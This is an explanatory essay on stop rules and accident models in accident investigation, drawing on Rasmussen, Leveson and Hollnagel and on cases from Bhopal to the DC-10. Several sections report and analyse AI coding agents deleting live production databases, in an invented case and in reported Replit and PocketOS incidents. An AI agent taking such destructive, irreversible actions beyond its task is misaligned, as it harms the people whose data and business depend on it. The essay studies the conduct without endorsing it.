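# Stop rules and "what you look for is what you find" in accident investigation

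## Why an accident investigation has to stop somewhere

An accident investigation is an organised inquiry into why something went wrong, usually meant to keep it from happening again. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes detailed international rules for civil aviation investigations as an annex to its founding treaty. Under the 2010 edition of ICAO's *Annex 13*, investigators gather and analyse information, draw conclusions, determine causes or contributing factors and, where appropriate, recommend changes. Their sole objective is prevention, not apportioning blame or liability.

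An investigation team secures the evidence (wreckage, recordings, documents and witness accounts), reconstructs what happened and in what order, asks why, and writes a report. Aviation reports follow the same sequence. *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*, a summary for pilots from IFALPA (the international federation of airline pilots' associations), describes a final report as setting out factual information, then analysis, then conclusions that include both immediate causes and "deeper systemic causes". The phrase does not specify how deep those causes should go.

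In *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods*, a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, Hollnagel and Speziali (2008) distinguish the investigation from the analysis. The investigation is the whole process, from initial planning to checking whether the recommendations had any effect. The analysis is the part in which people use the data they have to work out why the accident happened. The method of analysis also affects the evidence, because an organisation that regularly uses one method tends to collect the data that method needs.

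### Causes, root causes and contributing factors

The simplest explanation of an accident is an event chain, in which each event leads to the next until the loss occurs. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) gives one for the 1984 gas release at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 2,000 people on conservative estimates. A worker washes out some pipes without inserting a safety disk. Water leaks into a tank of methyl isocyanate, an explosion follows, a relief valve opens, the gas escapes, and the wind carries it over nearby houses. Both the company and the Indian government blamed the worker.

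A chain written this way has a first link, and readers easily take it for the origin of the accident. The root cause is the one investigators stop at and present as that origin. Practitioners usually define it more ambitiously, as the factor that, if corrected, would prevent the accident from recurring. Hollnagel and Speziali object that even if removing a factor would have prevented one accident, the same outcome may still come about another way. Leveson makes the same point about Bhopal, where she thinks some other event would have triggered a loss if the pipe washing had not.

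Another definition of root cause, from a draft NASA procedure that Leveson quotes, is the first action or failure to act in the chain that policy, practice or procedure could have controlled. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a textbook chapter that the University of Glasgow hosts online, defines root causes as those that threaten future safety and "causal factors" as those that belong to a single incident. An investigator who applied these definitions to the same accident could find different root causes.

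A contributing factor has to meet a weaker test than a cause. ICAO defines it as any action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or its consequences less severe. IFALPA, the pilots' federation, reproduces this definition in *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023). The federation wants the term to replace "causes" altogether, arguing that the media often read only the paragraph headed "causes" and that the word always implies blame. Investigators in Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and Uruguay have dropped the word or never used it. The change may well make reports fairer, but it doesn't shorten the list of factors an investigation could include, because many more things make an accident more likely than actually cause it.

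### Three families of accident model

Any choice of causes depends on an accident model, a set of assumptions about how accidents happen and which kinds of factor matter. Leveson argues that everyone who explains an accident relies on one, often without knowing it. The methods that Hollnagel and Speziali survey are based on three broad families of model.

In a simple linear model, each event causes the next, like a row of falling dominoes. Root cause analysis assumes this model, so the investigator traces events backwards from the accident and looks for the one whose removal would have prevented it.

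In a complex linear model, several chains of causes combine, including hidden conditions and failed barriers. The best-known example is psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which each slice is a defence, each hole is a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Investigators who use it look for both mistakes by the people on the spot and weaknesses that designers and managers created long before.

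A systemic model explains accidents by interactions and control relations across a whole system, in which every part may have worked much as usual. Leveson's model, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem, so an investigator who uses it asks why the controls failed to keep the system within safe limits. An investigator who uses Hollnagel's model, FRAM, looks for ordinary variations in everyday work that combined unexpectedly.

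The choice among these families of models affects which causes investigators find. Hollnagel named this effect "what you look for is what you find". A wider model also gives investigators more places to look, which makes it harder to know when they have looked far enough.

### An invented case: the deleted database

The case that follows is invented, but similar incidents have been reported. Fortune (2025) reported that an AI agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live company database during a freeze on changes. (An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using software tools.) In Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the founder of PocketOS, a small software company, said that a coding agent deleted the company's entire production database and its backups in nine seconds in April 2026.

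In the invented case, a firm that handles bookings for veterinary clinics buys a coding agent from a vendor. A developer asks the agent to delete old test data. Minutes later the firm's live production database, which holds every clinic's appointments, is gone, and the firm cannot restore it. An investigator starts from the loss and keeps asking why.

1. The agent sent a command that deleted the production database.
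2. It sent the command because it misread the task and took the production database for a test copy with a similar name.
3. The command went through because the firm had given the agent an administrator's permissions, which covered everything in the firm's cloud account.
4. The loss was permanent because the backups turned out to be unusable, and nobody knew this because nobody had ever tested them.
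5. The firm had skipped the review of permissions and the backup test because it rushed the agent into service in two weeks, ahead of a product launch.
6. The agent acted on a guess, when it could have asked the developer, because the vendor had trained the model mainly to finish tasks and had given it little reward for stopping to check.
7. The vendor trained it that way because buyers, this firm included, had an incentive to pick the agent that got through the most work with the fewest interruptions.
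8. Vendors and buyers could go on like this because no law or industry standard required a person to confirm the deletion of live data.

All eight statements are true within the story, and each answers a reasonable question. The eighth need not be the last. Somebody could ask why there was no rule, and the answer might be that agents came into use faster than legislators could follow, or that vendors had argued against regulation. Each of those answers has its own explanation.

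The usual test for a cause is to ask whether the accident would still happen without it. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques* recommends this counterfactual test for separating causal factors from the mere surroundings of an incident, and it does that well. It rules out the colour of the office walls, for example. But it eliminates none of the factors listed here. With narrower permissions the command would fail, with a tested backup the firm would lose only an afternoon, and with a slower rollout somebody would probably catch both problems. The absence of a rule passes less surely, since firms sometimes ignore rules, but a rule would at least have lowered the odds of the accident, which is enough to make its absence a contributing factor in ICAO's sense.

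NASA's draft definition seems more promising because it requires a root cause to be something that policy or procedure could have controlled. But it works only once somebody has decided whose policy counts. The firm could have controlled the permissions, the vendor could have controlled the training, and a legislature could have written the rule. An investigator working for the firm and one working for a legislature could both apply the definition correctly and name different root causes.

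The numbering also makes the case look more like a single chain of causes than it is. The broad permissions explain why the deletion went through. The untested backups explain why the damage lasted, but they did not cause the broad permissions, and the vendor's training has no bearing on the backups. The investigator has therefore been choosing among branches and has left several unexplored, including why the two databases had such similar names, why the cloud provider carried out so drastic a command without a delay, and why nobody was watching the agent as it worked.

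Published accounts of the PocketOS deletion already differ in this way. The AI-generated summary on the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* emphasizes the cloud provider, Railway, whose system let the same call wipe the backups. Live Science reports that the founder offered the episode as a warning to companies racing to give agents access to real-world tools. These accounts are compatible, but they focus on different causes, so someone who read only one would have a different idea of what to fix than someone who read another.

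### The same difficulty in real investigations

The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, illustrates both problems, the choice of branch and the choice of depth. The pilots asked for clearance to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo. One of them then typed "R" into the flight management system, the computer that was handling navigation. The letter stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes that the pilots made the request and that one of them then typed "R", but Leveson lists seven plausible explanations for the link between these events. The pilot did not verify the effect of the change on the flight path. He skipped the normal check by his colleague. The approach chart and the computer used different identifiers for Rozo. The computer did not warn that the first beacon on its list was not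 the nearest. The airline had not trained its crews on duplicate identifiers, the chart supplier had not told airlines about the mismatch, and no worldwide standard governed such databases. Leveson thinks a full understanding needs all seven, and that the choice of a single explanation may reveal more about the person choosing it than about the crash.

How far back an investigation goes can matter just as much, as in the friendly-fire shootdown of a US Army helicopter over the no-fly zone in Iraq in 1994. In the official report's chain of events, the helicopter pilots had not switched to the radio frequency required in the zone, which makes them look partly responsible. An independent account, which Leveson compares with the official one, goes back one step further. The American commander of the operation had exempted helicopters from the requirement because of a different safety concern,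 so the pilots were following orders. Adding this step changes the judgement on the pilots, even if every fact in the official chain is correct.

Stopping in the wrong place can also leave a hazard in place. In June 1972, a cargo door opened in flight on an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the pilot landed the plane. Government investigators and engineers at the subcontractor that had designed the fuselage recommended changes to the aircraft. The manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, blamed the incident entirely on the baggage handler who had closed the door, and settled for a fix that would stop handlers from forcing it shut. In March 1974, the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened near Paris, the floor collapsed again, and 346 people died. Leveson chose these cases to argue for a systemic model, so they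 show the harm a badly placed stop can do, but not how often it happens.

An investigation cannot go on forever, because money, time and evidence run out and the people who have to make repairs need a report. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010), which governs air accident investigations, ties the scope of an investigation to the safety lessons it can yield and to the cost-efficient use of investigators' resources. That is a sensible reason to stop somewhere, but someone still has to judge where.

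A stop rule is the condition under which an investigator stops looking for earlier causes, and investigators seldom state theirs. The term comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, Rasmussen (1991) argued that finding the causes of an accident after the fact depends on a pragmatic stop rule, which has ethical and legal implications as well as theoretical ones. In the database case, an investigator could find a faulty agent, a careless firm or a gap in the law, depending on the stop rule.

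## Rasmussen's account of where causal tracing stops

Rasmussen came to stop rules while working at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, through the practical problem of predicting how reliable a new plant would be. Engineers needed to know how often components fail and people make mistakes, and they took those figures from analyses of past accidents. The figures therefore depended on what the analysts had counted as a cause. Leplat and Rasmussen (1984), in *Analysis of Human Errors in Industrial Incidents and Accidents*, concluded that how far back to trace an accident is a matter of practical judgement and depends on the purpose of the analysis.

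Rasmussen developed that remark into an argument in *Coping Safely with Complex Systems* (1989) and, most fully, in *Human error and the problem of causality in analysis of accidents* (1990). The argument begins with the kind of explanation an accident report gives.

### Explaining by types of event

An engineer can describe a system with equations that relate measurable quantities, such as the pressure and temperature in a tank. The equations always hold and don't single out one quantity as the cause of the others. Bertrand Russell made this point in 1913 about the planets, whose motions follow from a formula that doesn't label anything as cause or effect. The engineer can also describe the system through objects and events: a valve sticks, the pressure rises, the tank bursts. Causes appear only in this second kind of description. Rasmussen held that deterministic equations cannot capture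 a complex system that includes people, which is why analysts usually resort to objects and events.

Causal explanations connect types of event. Rasmussen's example is the statement that a short circuit caused a house fire. It means that the sort of short circuit that can start a fire happened in the sort of house that can burn. It doesn't rest on a law of nature, since most short circuits only blow a fuse. People who live in wooden houses with exposed wiring will accept the explanation at once, but people who live in brick houses will want to know why the fuse didn't blow and what burned. To satisfy them, the speaker has to break the story into smaller steps until each one looks familiar to them.

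Peter Ladkin, who writes about the logic of accident analysis, raises a related difficulty. "A causes B" is a general statement that holds almost every time, other things being equal, whereas an accident is a single event. He asks whether, in a single case, A must have caused C if A caused B and B caused C. Anyone who traces an accident backwards assumes that it did. In the database case, buyers preferred agents that worked without interruption, the vendor trained its model to suit them, the model guessed when it could have asked, and the guess destroyed the data. Each link is plausible, yet it sounds odd to say that the buyers' preferences deleted the database. This may be partly because each link holds only most of the time, so the connection between the preferences and the deletion is weaker than any single link.

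### What the analyst takes for granted

Whether a step needs further explanation depends on what the analyst regards as normal. Rasmussen called this sense of what is normal the analyst's frame of reference. Analysts rarely describe it in their reports because they take it for granted.

Leplat and Rasmussen describe a method, based on one from the French safety institute INRS, that shows how much this background matters. The analyst lists every departure from the usual way of working and draws an arrow from X to Y if Y would not have happened without X. In their example, a driver has a cargo to deliver, but his usual lorry has broken down, so he takes an unfamiliar replacement with faulty brakes. The lorry is overloaded. Road repairs have closed his normal route, and the detour has an unexpectedly steep slope. He loses control, fails to follow a curve, hits a wall and is severely injured.

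The diagram records the breakdown, the brakes, the load, the closed road and the slope because all of them were unusual. It leaves out normal conditions that were just as necessary for the accident, unless the analyst adds them. Leplat and Rasmussen recommend adding some. For a workshop accident in which a drill caught a worker's clothing, they would add that the drill was turning. But someone still has to decide what was usual. If this firm's lorries always went out overloaded, an analyst who compared the day with the firm's normal practice would leave out the load, even though the extra weight strained the brakes just as much.

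The arrows depend on judgement too. In the workshop accident, one link is physical, because the drill cannot catch clothing that doesn't touch it. Another is operational (the machine runs because the operator pressed the starter), and another is organisational (it runs because a supervisor gave an order). Leveson, drawing on Leplat's work, says that when several kinds of link are available, analysts use the ones that fit their own understanding of the situation.

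### When the search ends

In Rasmussen's account, a search for causes can end when the analyst reaches an event that is both abnormal and familiar. A normal event doesn't seem to explain why this day went differently from others, and an unfamiliar one leads people to ask what caused it. For example, most people would accept a burst tyre as an explanation, but they would ask why a tyre had dissolved.

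A search can also end when the analyst reaches something with a known cure. Leplat and Rasmussen give the example of a component that is easy to replace. Analysts typically take its failure as the cause and look into its design or manufacture only if special circumstances require it.

*The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, a chapter on accident explanation, quotes Nietzsche's remark that tracing something unknown back to something familiar relieves and satisfies us. As a modern example, it cites Nicolas Sarkozy, then president of France, who asked for results as quickly as possible after a military shooting accident in June 2008 so that "exemplary consequences" could follow. The chapter infers that people often prefer an acceptable explanation now to a meaningful one later. One remark and one example are weak evidence for a general habit, but they illustrate why a familiar cause is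 tempting when people are waiting for an answer.

Rasmussen's account amounts to a short procedure:

1. Start with the loss.
2. Step back to something without which it would not have happened.
3. Test whether this factor meets the stopping condition.
4. If it does, report it as the cause. If it doesn't, treat it as the next thing to explain and go back to step 2.

The facts of the accident limit which factors an honest investigator can choose at step 2, although several usually qualify. The stopping condition at step 3 has to come from something other than those facts.

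### Why the search so often ends with human error

In an article on whether human error is a useful concept for designers, Rasmussen observed that the root cause typically turns out to be a mistake by someone directly involved, such as a pilot, process operator or train driver. His account of where causal tracing stops helps explain why.

Few people question a mistake as an explanation, because everybody knows that people make them. A mistake is also hard to investigate further. An investigator can send a cracked pipe to a laboratory, but when an operator has closed the wrong valve, the investigator has to work out what the operator was thinking. Leplat and Rasmussen point out that nobody can observe those mental steps directly. The analyst has to infer them from the task and the outward form of the mistake, which requires a model of how people process information. Leveson credits Rasmussen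 with the suggestion that this difficulty of tracing causes "through" a human is a practical reason why so many searches end with an operator.

The operator is also closer to the loss than the managers and planners who shaped the operator's work. Their decisions about staffing, schedules or equipment often looked normal at the time, so an analyst looking for abnormal events can easily overlook them. Rasmussen added that such decisions tend to lie on side branches of the causal tree, where they set the conditions for the accident but are not part of the sequence of events that led to it.

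It isn't even clear what should count as an error. People vary in how they do a task, and they usually notice and correct problems before any harm results. Leplat and Rasmussen argue that these variations become errors only in an "unkind" environment, one that doesn't allow immediate correction. They would rather call such errors misfits between person and machine. If the cloud provider in the database case had held every deletion for a day, the developer could have cancelled this one, and probably nobody would have recorded an error, even though the agent would have misread the task in the same way.

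Several people at Bhopal could be named as the one who erred. Leveson writes that the worker who washed the pipes reportedly knew that the valves leaked, but did not check whether anyone had isolated the pipe because, he said, that was not his job. The maintenance department was supposed to insert the safety disk, but the maintenance sheet did not mention the task, and the man responsible for it had not turned up for his shift. A second-shift supervisor should have overseen the washing, but the company had abolished the post to save money. An investigator could stop at the worker, the absent man or the abolished post, and in the first two cases the report would probably call the cause human error.

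Leveson's *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (2004) gives some evidence that this pattern extends beyond Bhopal. She analysed recent aerospace accidents that involved software and found that most of the official reports stopped once they had assigned blame, usually to the operators. They did not explain why the operators had made their mistakes, or why nobody had caught the errors in the software requirements before the software went into use. She doesn't say how many reports "most" covers, and accidents involving software may not be typical. Rasmussen thought the habit of stopping at blame had led organisations to put great effort into training schemes and safety campaigns, and researchers to try to classify human behaviour into types of error "without any significant success".

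AI agents now sometimes do the operator's work, and "the agent misread the task" is a tempting place to stop for similar reasons. The mistake is familiar to anyone who has used a language model, and its cause is hard to identify.

### Three purposes, three stopping points

Rasmussen (1990) distinguished three reasons for analysing an accident, each with its own stopping point.

An analyst trying to explain an accident traces the causes back until the sequence of events makes sense, usually at a familiar abnormal event. The analyst can stop at a failed component if components of that type are known to fail occasionally. But if the consequences were so severe that a sensible designer would have chosen a better component, the analyst is likely to keep tracing and find a design error.

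An analyst who wants to allocate blame looks for a person who made an error while in control of their actions. Traditionally, someone who was physically forced to act or had an epileptic seizure was not in control. Rasmussen asked whether psychological conditions should also count as a loss of control, since operators respond to strange events with habits they formed in normal work. Managers who planned that work had time to think and may have had more control than the operator. But the analyst may never trace the accident back to their decisions, because those decisions were normal events.

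An analyst who wants to improve the system stops where an effective cure is known. They needn't concentrate on abnormal events, because changing a normal part of the work can prevent the accident just as well. Leplat and Rasmussen suggest searching the diagram of an accident for points where a change would have broken the sequence. One kind of change removes a departure from normal, for instance by replacing a worn tyre or giving the driver better information. Another leads somebody to notice the danger and correct it in time. Where several conditions had to coincide, removing one is enough.

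They admit that changes that would have prevented one particular accident are very easy to think of, so they suggest overlaying the diagrams of many similar accidents and keeping the changes that would have helped repeatedly. Researchers who had combined diagrams of drilling-machine accidents this way found that they first had to agree on conventions, including tracing every accident back to the same stage. Otherwise, a cause could look common merely because some analysts had gone further back than others.

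Leveson reduces the list to two purposes, blame and prevention, and says that when the aim is blame, the search often stops as soon as it reaches someone or something suitable to blame, which may be too early to prevent the next accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causation in the law similarly distinguishes selecting the condition that best explains an outcome from attributing responsibility for the outcome to an agent. At Bhopal, for example, Union Carbide's lawyers argued that a saboteur had let the water into the tank. Leveson notes that this matters a great deal for legal liability but, given the state of the plant, makes no difference to understanding why the accident happened.

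An investigator can run the same procedure on the database case once for each purpose. Suppose the investigator works for the firm, where an engineer set the agent's permissions and a manager set the two-week deadline.

| Factor reached | To explain: is it abnormal and familiar? | To blame: did a person err while in control? | To improve: is an effective cure known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sent the command that deleted the database | No. It is puzzling that an agent told to clear test data did this. Go on. | No. The agent is not a person. Go on. | No. An agent that can send no commands is useless. Go on. |
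| The agent took the production database for a test copy with a similar name | Yes. People mix up similar names all the time. **Stop.** | No, for the same reason. Go on. | Only in part. The firm cannot retrain the model, and new names would fix only this pair. Go on. |
| The firm had given the agent an administrator's permissions | | Doubtful. The engineer set them but had no time for a review. Go on. | Yes. Narrower permissions are easy to set and would have blocked the command. **Stop.** |
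| The firm had skipped the review to meet the deadline | | Yes. The manager could have chosen a later date. **Stop.** | |

The first report would name a mix-up between two databases as the cause, the second a manager's decision to skip a safety review, and the third excessive permissions. None of them would contain a false statement. In this case, the search for someone to blame goes back furthest, the reverse of what Leveson would expect, partly because an AI agent did the operator's work. If a human contractor had typed the command, a search for blame could have stopped in the first row.

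The investigator's purpose doesn't determine every answer in the table. A stricter investigator might have stopped at the engineer, reasoning that anyone can refuse to grant permissions they haven't checked. An investigator who followed the branch about the backups could have stopped at the missing backup test, which also has a known cure. An investigator at the vendor would see the cures differently, because the vendor can retrain the model. A cure ends the search only for someone who can apply it, so the cause identified depends in large part on which organisation investigates.

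### Missing evidence and unwelcome causes

Leveson gives two further reasons for stopping that don't depend on what the investigator is trying to achieve. One is that the trail disappears because information is missing. At Bhopal, the managers stopped logging the tank temperatures after turning off the refrigeration, so an investigator would have had no log of how warm a tank had been in the preceding weeks. When a search ends for lack of records, the honest thing is to report a gap. The danger is that the investigator instead reports the last documented factor as the root cause.

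The other reason is political. An investigator may settle on a cause because it is acceptable to the people concerned, and leave others out because they would embarrass the organisation or its contractors. One of Leveson's examples is a China Airlines Airbus A300 that crashed on its approach to Nagoya, Japan, in April 1994, killing 264 passengers and crew. The design of the flight control software was a factor. Earlier incidents with the same type of aircraft had led to a service bulletin, a notice to airlines describing a modification to the flight control computers. But nobody had labelled the computer problem a "cause" of those incidents, so the bulletin recommended the modification without requiring it. China Airlines decided it was not urgent and could wait until the computers next needed repair.

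Leveson's evidence for politics in this case is weak, since she says only that the missing label was "perhaps" at least partly political. The case is stronger evidence that labels have consequences. People already knew about the problem and had a remedy, but the remedy was optional, so the airline could put it off.

### Whether this makes causes unreal

Even if investigators stop by convention, accidents can still have real causes, not just causes that somebody has chosen. Whether a factor made a difference to an accident is separate from whether people choose to call it the cause. The counterfactual test is a way to judge whether it made a difference. Ladkin warns that the usual logical notions do not quite give a full definition of a cause, but the test is enough here. Whether sound brakes would have held the lorry on the slope depends on the brakes, the weight and the gradient, not on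 who is investigating.

The best-known account of how people choose among such factors is *Causation in the Law*, by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They argued that courts decide what caused a harm by using a distinction everyone makes in daily life, between causes and "mere conditions". Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, summarises and criticises their account. When an arsonist burns down a house, the fire needs both the arsonist's act and oxygen, but people call only the act a cause. When a car crashes because its brakes fail, people name the brakes and ignore the running engine, although the car would not have crashed with the engine off.

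Hart and Honoré proposed that a necessary factor counts as a cause if it is either a voluntary human act or an abnormal condition. What is abnormal depends on the setting. Oxygen can be the cause of a fire in a laboratory designed to keep it out. It also depends on who is asking, so people who agree on the facts can name different causes. An Indian peasant may say that drought caused a famine, while the World Food authority blames the government's failure to build up reserves, because other countries have reserves and it regards their absence as abnormal.

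A later event can also stop an earlier factor from counting as the cause. If one person drops a lit cigarette in dry bracken and another deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, Hart and Honoré say the second person caused the forest fire. There are exceptions, as when someone leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York and a thief takes it. The thief's act is voluntary, but theft is such a common result that the owner's carelessness still counts as a cause of the loss.

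Much of Hart and Honoré's account matches Rasmussen's. Their abnormal condition corresponds to his abnormal event, and in both accounts what is abnormal depends on a background that the person judging takes for granted. Their voluntary act corresponds to his person in control, at whom a search for blame stops. But Hart and Honoré thought that the distinction between causes and conditions was often a matter of fact and seldom mere legal policy. They held that people who share a purpose and a sense of what is normal tend to pick the same cause, so the choice can depend on interests without being arbitrary.

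Lipton accepts that selection depends on interests but thinks Hart and Honoré rely too heavily on abnormality. Normal things can also be causes. Many elderly people die of pneumonia, but pneumonia still explains each of those deaths. In another of Hart and Honoré's examples, a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. Lipton points out that the parsnips would still help explain the indigestion if he ate them at every meal. This objection supports Rasmussen's complaint about accident reports. A manager's routine decision to cut maintenance can be as much a cause as the valve that stuck, and an investigator who records only the unusual will miss it.

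Lipton also discusses a factor that was necessary for an accident but did not cause it. A driver speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at a junction. If he had never speeded, he would have reached the junction at a different time and missed the lorry. But nobody would say the speeding caused the crash, because it did not make a crash more likely. Lipton thinks that raising the likelihood of the effect is central to being a cause. This requirement does not depend on the investigator's purpose, and it rules out some candidates in the database case. If the developer had been off sick that day, nobody would have asked the agent to delete anything and the data would have survived, but her being at work was not a cause of the loss in any useful sense. All eight factors in the original list still meet the requirement, because each made a loss of this kind more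 likely.

So whether a factor belongs on the list is a matter of fact, but which factor an investigator reports as the cause depends on the investigator's purpose. Rasmussen's account of where tracing stops needs only the second point, but analysis for improvement also needs the first, because it assumes that causes are real. For example, narrower permissions will protect the next database only if the permissions made a difference to this one.

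Leveson goes further than this in places, calling the choice of an initiating event "arbitrary" and finding no more basis for separating direct from contributory causes than for picking a root cause. Her own cases count against the strongest reading of that claim. After the Windsor incident, McDonnell Douglas traced the cause only as far as the baggage handler, and the Paris crash followed. If the aim was to prevent another accident, that was a bad place to stop because of how the DC-10's door and floor were built. Once the purpose is fixed, an investigator can stop in the wrong place, and later events can show it.

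Rasmussen made a bolder claim in 1997, in a passage that Leveson quotes. Leveson argues that another trigger would have caused the Bhopal accident if the actual one hadn't. Rasmussen said the same of accidents in general, because many people's ordinary efforts to produce more at lower cost prepare the way for an accident over time. This is a claim about how organisations behave, and the argument about stop rules doesn't establish it. The evidence for it at Bhopal is good, because a similar leak had happened there the year before and several safety systems were out of service or too small for the job. For the firm that lost its database, an investigator would have to find out how many other ways of losing the data had been open before the agent found one.

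## How an accident model selects the causes that are found

At each step back in Rasmussen's procedure, several factors usually qualify as the next thing to explain, and an investigator can follow only some of them. In the database case, one investigator might follow the broad permissions and spend a week with the firm's engineers. Another might follow the agent's guess and spend the week asking the vendor how it trained the model. The choice need not be conscious, and it tends to come from the accident model the investigator brought to the case. Hollnagel called this effect "what you look for is what you find", or WYLFIWYF.

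### The origin of the principle

The phrase "what you look for is what you find" goes back to Hollnagel's *Investigations as an impediment to learning* (2008), a chapter in a book on resilience engineering. Hollnagel and Speziali cited it the same year in their survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, writing that investigations "seem" to conform to the principle. They were firmer about the reasons, arguing that nobody can begin an investigation with a completely open mind or passively see what is there, and that a method always biases the investigation. People who do a root cause analysis, for example, tend to look for definite causes, while people who use the Swiss cheese model tend to look for latent (hidden) conditions.

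Rasmussen had already argued that analysts judge causes against a background they take for granted. According to Hollnagel's principle, much of that background comes from their methods, which an organisation can write down, teach and replace.

Few people seem to choose their accident model deliberately. In *What is Your Accident Model?*, a chapter of his field guide to human error, Sidney Dekker agrees with Leveson that people can rely on an accident model without knowing it. According to a bulletin from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE), the models provide the rationale for the methods but are "rarely visible or explicitly recognised". In *Process oriented evaluation nine accident investigation methods*, Strömgren, Bergqvist and Andersson had the impression that investigators often pick a method without reflecting on the choice or arguing for it.

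### Matching the method to the system

Hollnagel and Speziali did their survey because the Swedish nuclear regulator wanted to know how well a method called MTO found root causes compared with other methods. The Swedish nuclear industry had used MTO to investigate incidents since the 1990s. The name comes from the Swedish words for human, technology and organisation, and the method gives those three kinds of factor equal attention.

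The two researchers collected 21 methods, removed those that overlapped or were not really meant for investigating accidents, and sorted the rest by the kind of system each could handle. They classified systems by coupling and tractability, a scheme adapted from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984). A system is tightly coupled if trouble in one part spreads quickly to others and there is little slack or time to intervene. A system is tractable if people know how it works, can describe it simply, and can finish the description before the system changes. For example, the normal running of a post office is tractable, but that of a hospital emergency department is not.

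Four of the methods, including root cause analysis, suited loosely coupled, tractable systems. Three suited tightly coupled but tractable ones. Only FRAM and STAMP suited systems that were tightly coupled and intractable. Hollnagel and Speziali put nuclear power plants in this last category. They therefore thought an accident involving a whole plant needed FRAM or STAMP, although a simpler method might be enough for a failure confined to one component.

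On this view, whether a method's bias matters depends on how well the method fits the system. A simple method may be adequate for an injury on an assembly line, but it becomes a problem when people keep using it for systems it no longer fits. Hollnagel and Speziali estimated that investigation methods typically lag 20 years or more behind the technology. An AI agent with full access to a cloud account looks tightly coupled, because it can finish a deletion before anyone can object. It also looks fairly intractable, because nobody can fully describe how the model reaches its decisions. Hollnagel and Speziali's scheme would therefore call for FRAM or STAMP in the database case.

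The advice is partly circular, though. The regulator's foreword to the survey lists questions that should help people choose a method, such as whether the accident stayed within a clearly defined subsystem and whether the consequences were out of proportion to the triggering event. An investigator needs some idea of what happened and how far it reached to answer them, and the method is partly for finding that out. Someone who has looked only at the agent's commands could easily conclude that the accident stayed within one subsystem.

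### What eight manuals had in common

An investigator who has never thought about accident models may still follow a manual, and whoever wrote the manual had to assume something about how accidents happen. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight investigation manuals as part of a Swedish research project that began in 2006. They compared three aspects of the manuals:

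- the accident model, meaning the assumptions about how factors interact to cause or prevent an accident
- the scope, meaning the kinds of factor that the manual covers
- the system of investigation, meaning the activities that together make up an investigation

All eight manuals used complex linear models and generally covered human, technological, organisational and information factors. The researchers concluded that the causes investigators find reflect the assumptions of their accident model. They also observed that these causes typically became specific problems to fix, a pattern they called "what you find is what you fix".

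A complex linear model includes hidden conditions and failed barriers, so an investigator who followed one of these manuals would have reason to look beyond the operator. *Olycksutredning och sedan?* (roughly, "Accident investigation, and then what?"; Lundberg, Rollenhagen and colleagues, 2012), a later report from the same project, describes the approach as modern and broad. The investigator considers all four kinds of factor when asking what chance there was to act correctly in the situation, then asks how those factors arose, for instance through decisions higher up in the organisation. The manuals and policy documents gave strong support for analysis and for writing the report, but weaker and more varied support for designing remedies, introducing them and following them up.

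An investigator with such a manual would have more difficulty with the kind of accident FRAM is meant to explain, in which nothing clearly failed. Someone looking for failures may label an ordinary variation in the work as a failure, because the model offers no other way to explain the loss.

The 2009 study is better evidence of which models the manuals contained than of how those models affect findings. Manuals only describe how investigators should work. All eight manuals also used models from the same family, with no simple linear or systemic model for comparison, so the study could not show that a different model leads investigators to find different causes.

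Investigations can also be narrower in practice than the manual. In the same Swedish project, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed investigators and concluded that the factors that cause accidents can also affect investigations, and can make a promising, broad analysis much more limited. *Learning from accident investigations* compares the railway accident reports that the national boards of Sweden, Norway and Denmark issued in 2008 and 2009. In all three countries, most of the reported causes were technical malfunctions or human actions, which is consistent with a narrowed analysis. But a count of causes in published reports can't show whether the boards looked mainly for causes of that sort or most of the accidents really had them.

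### Where a factor can drop out

An investigator gets from an accident model to a published cause by choosing questions, collecting evidence, sorting it into categories and writing the report. A factor that contributed to the accident can be lost at any of these steps.

HERA, a method for European air traffic control, assumes that human error is the primary contributor to accidents. Its users identify the type of error, then its details and the mental process behind it, and only at the end consider the person's working conditions. Hollnagel and Speziali write that human errors are the only causes HERA is used to look for. An investigator who adapted HERA to the database case would ask what kind of mistake the agent made, but would have no particular reason to ask how the vendor had rewarded the model during training. Training would therefore be left out of the investigation before anyone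 had collected any evidence.

An investigator's questions determine whom they interview and which records they save. Suppose the investigator asks why nobody reviewed the permissions, but expects the answer to be an engineer's carelessness. They interview the engineer and copy the access logs, but don't interview the manager who set the two-week deadline or ask for the emails in which the manager defended it. This omission is especially hard to repair, because another investigator can reinterpret the file years later, but the missing emails may no longer exist.

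HFACS classifies the human causes of aviation accidents at four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. If the engineer says "we only had two weeks", an investigator could record time pressure as a precondition, alongside fatigue and poor communication. The manager's decision would then look like part of the situation, even though the manager could have decided differently. The buyers' preference for agents that work without interruption fits even less well, because the scheme has no level above the organisation.

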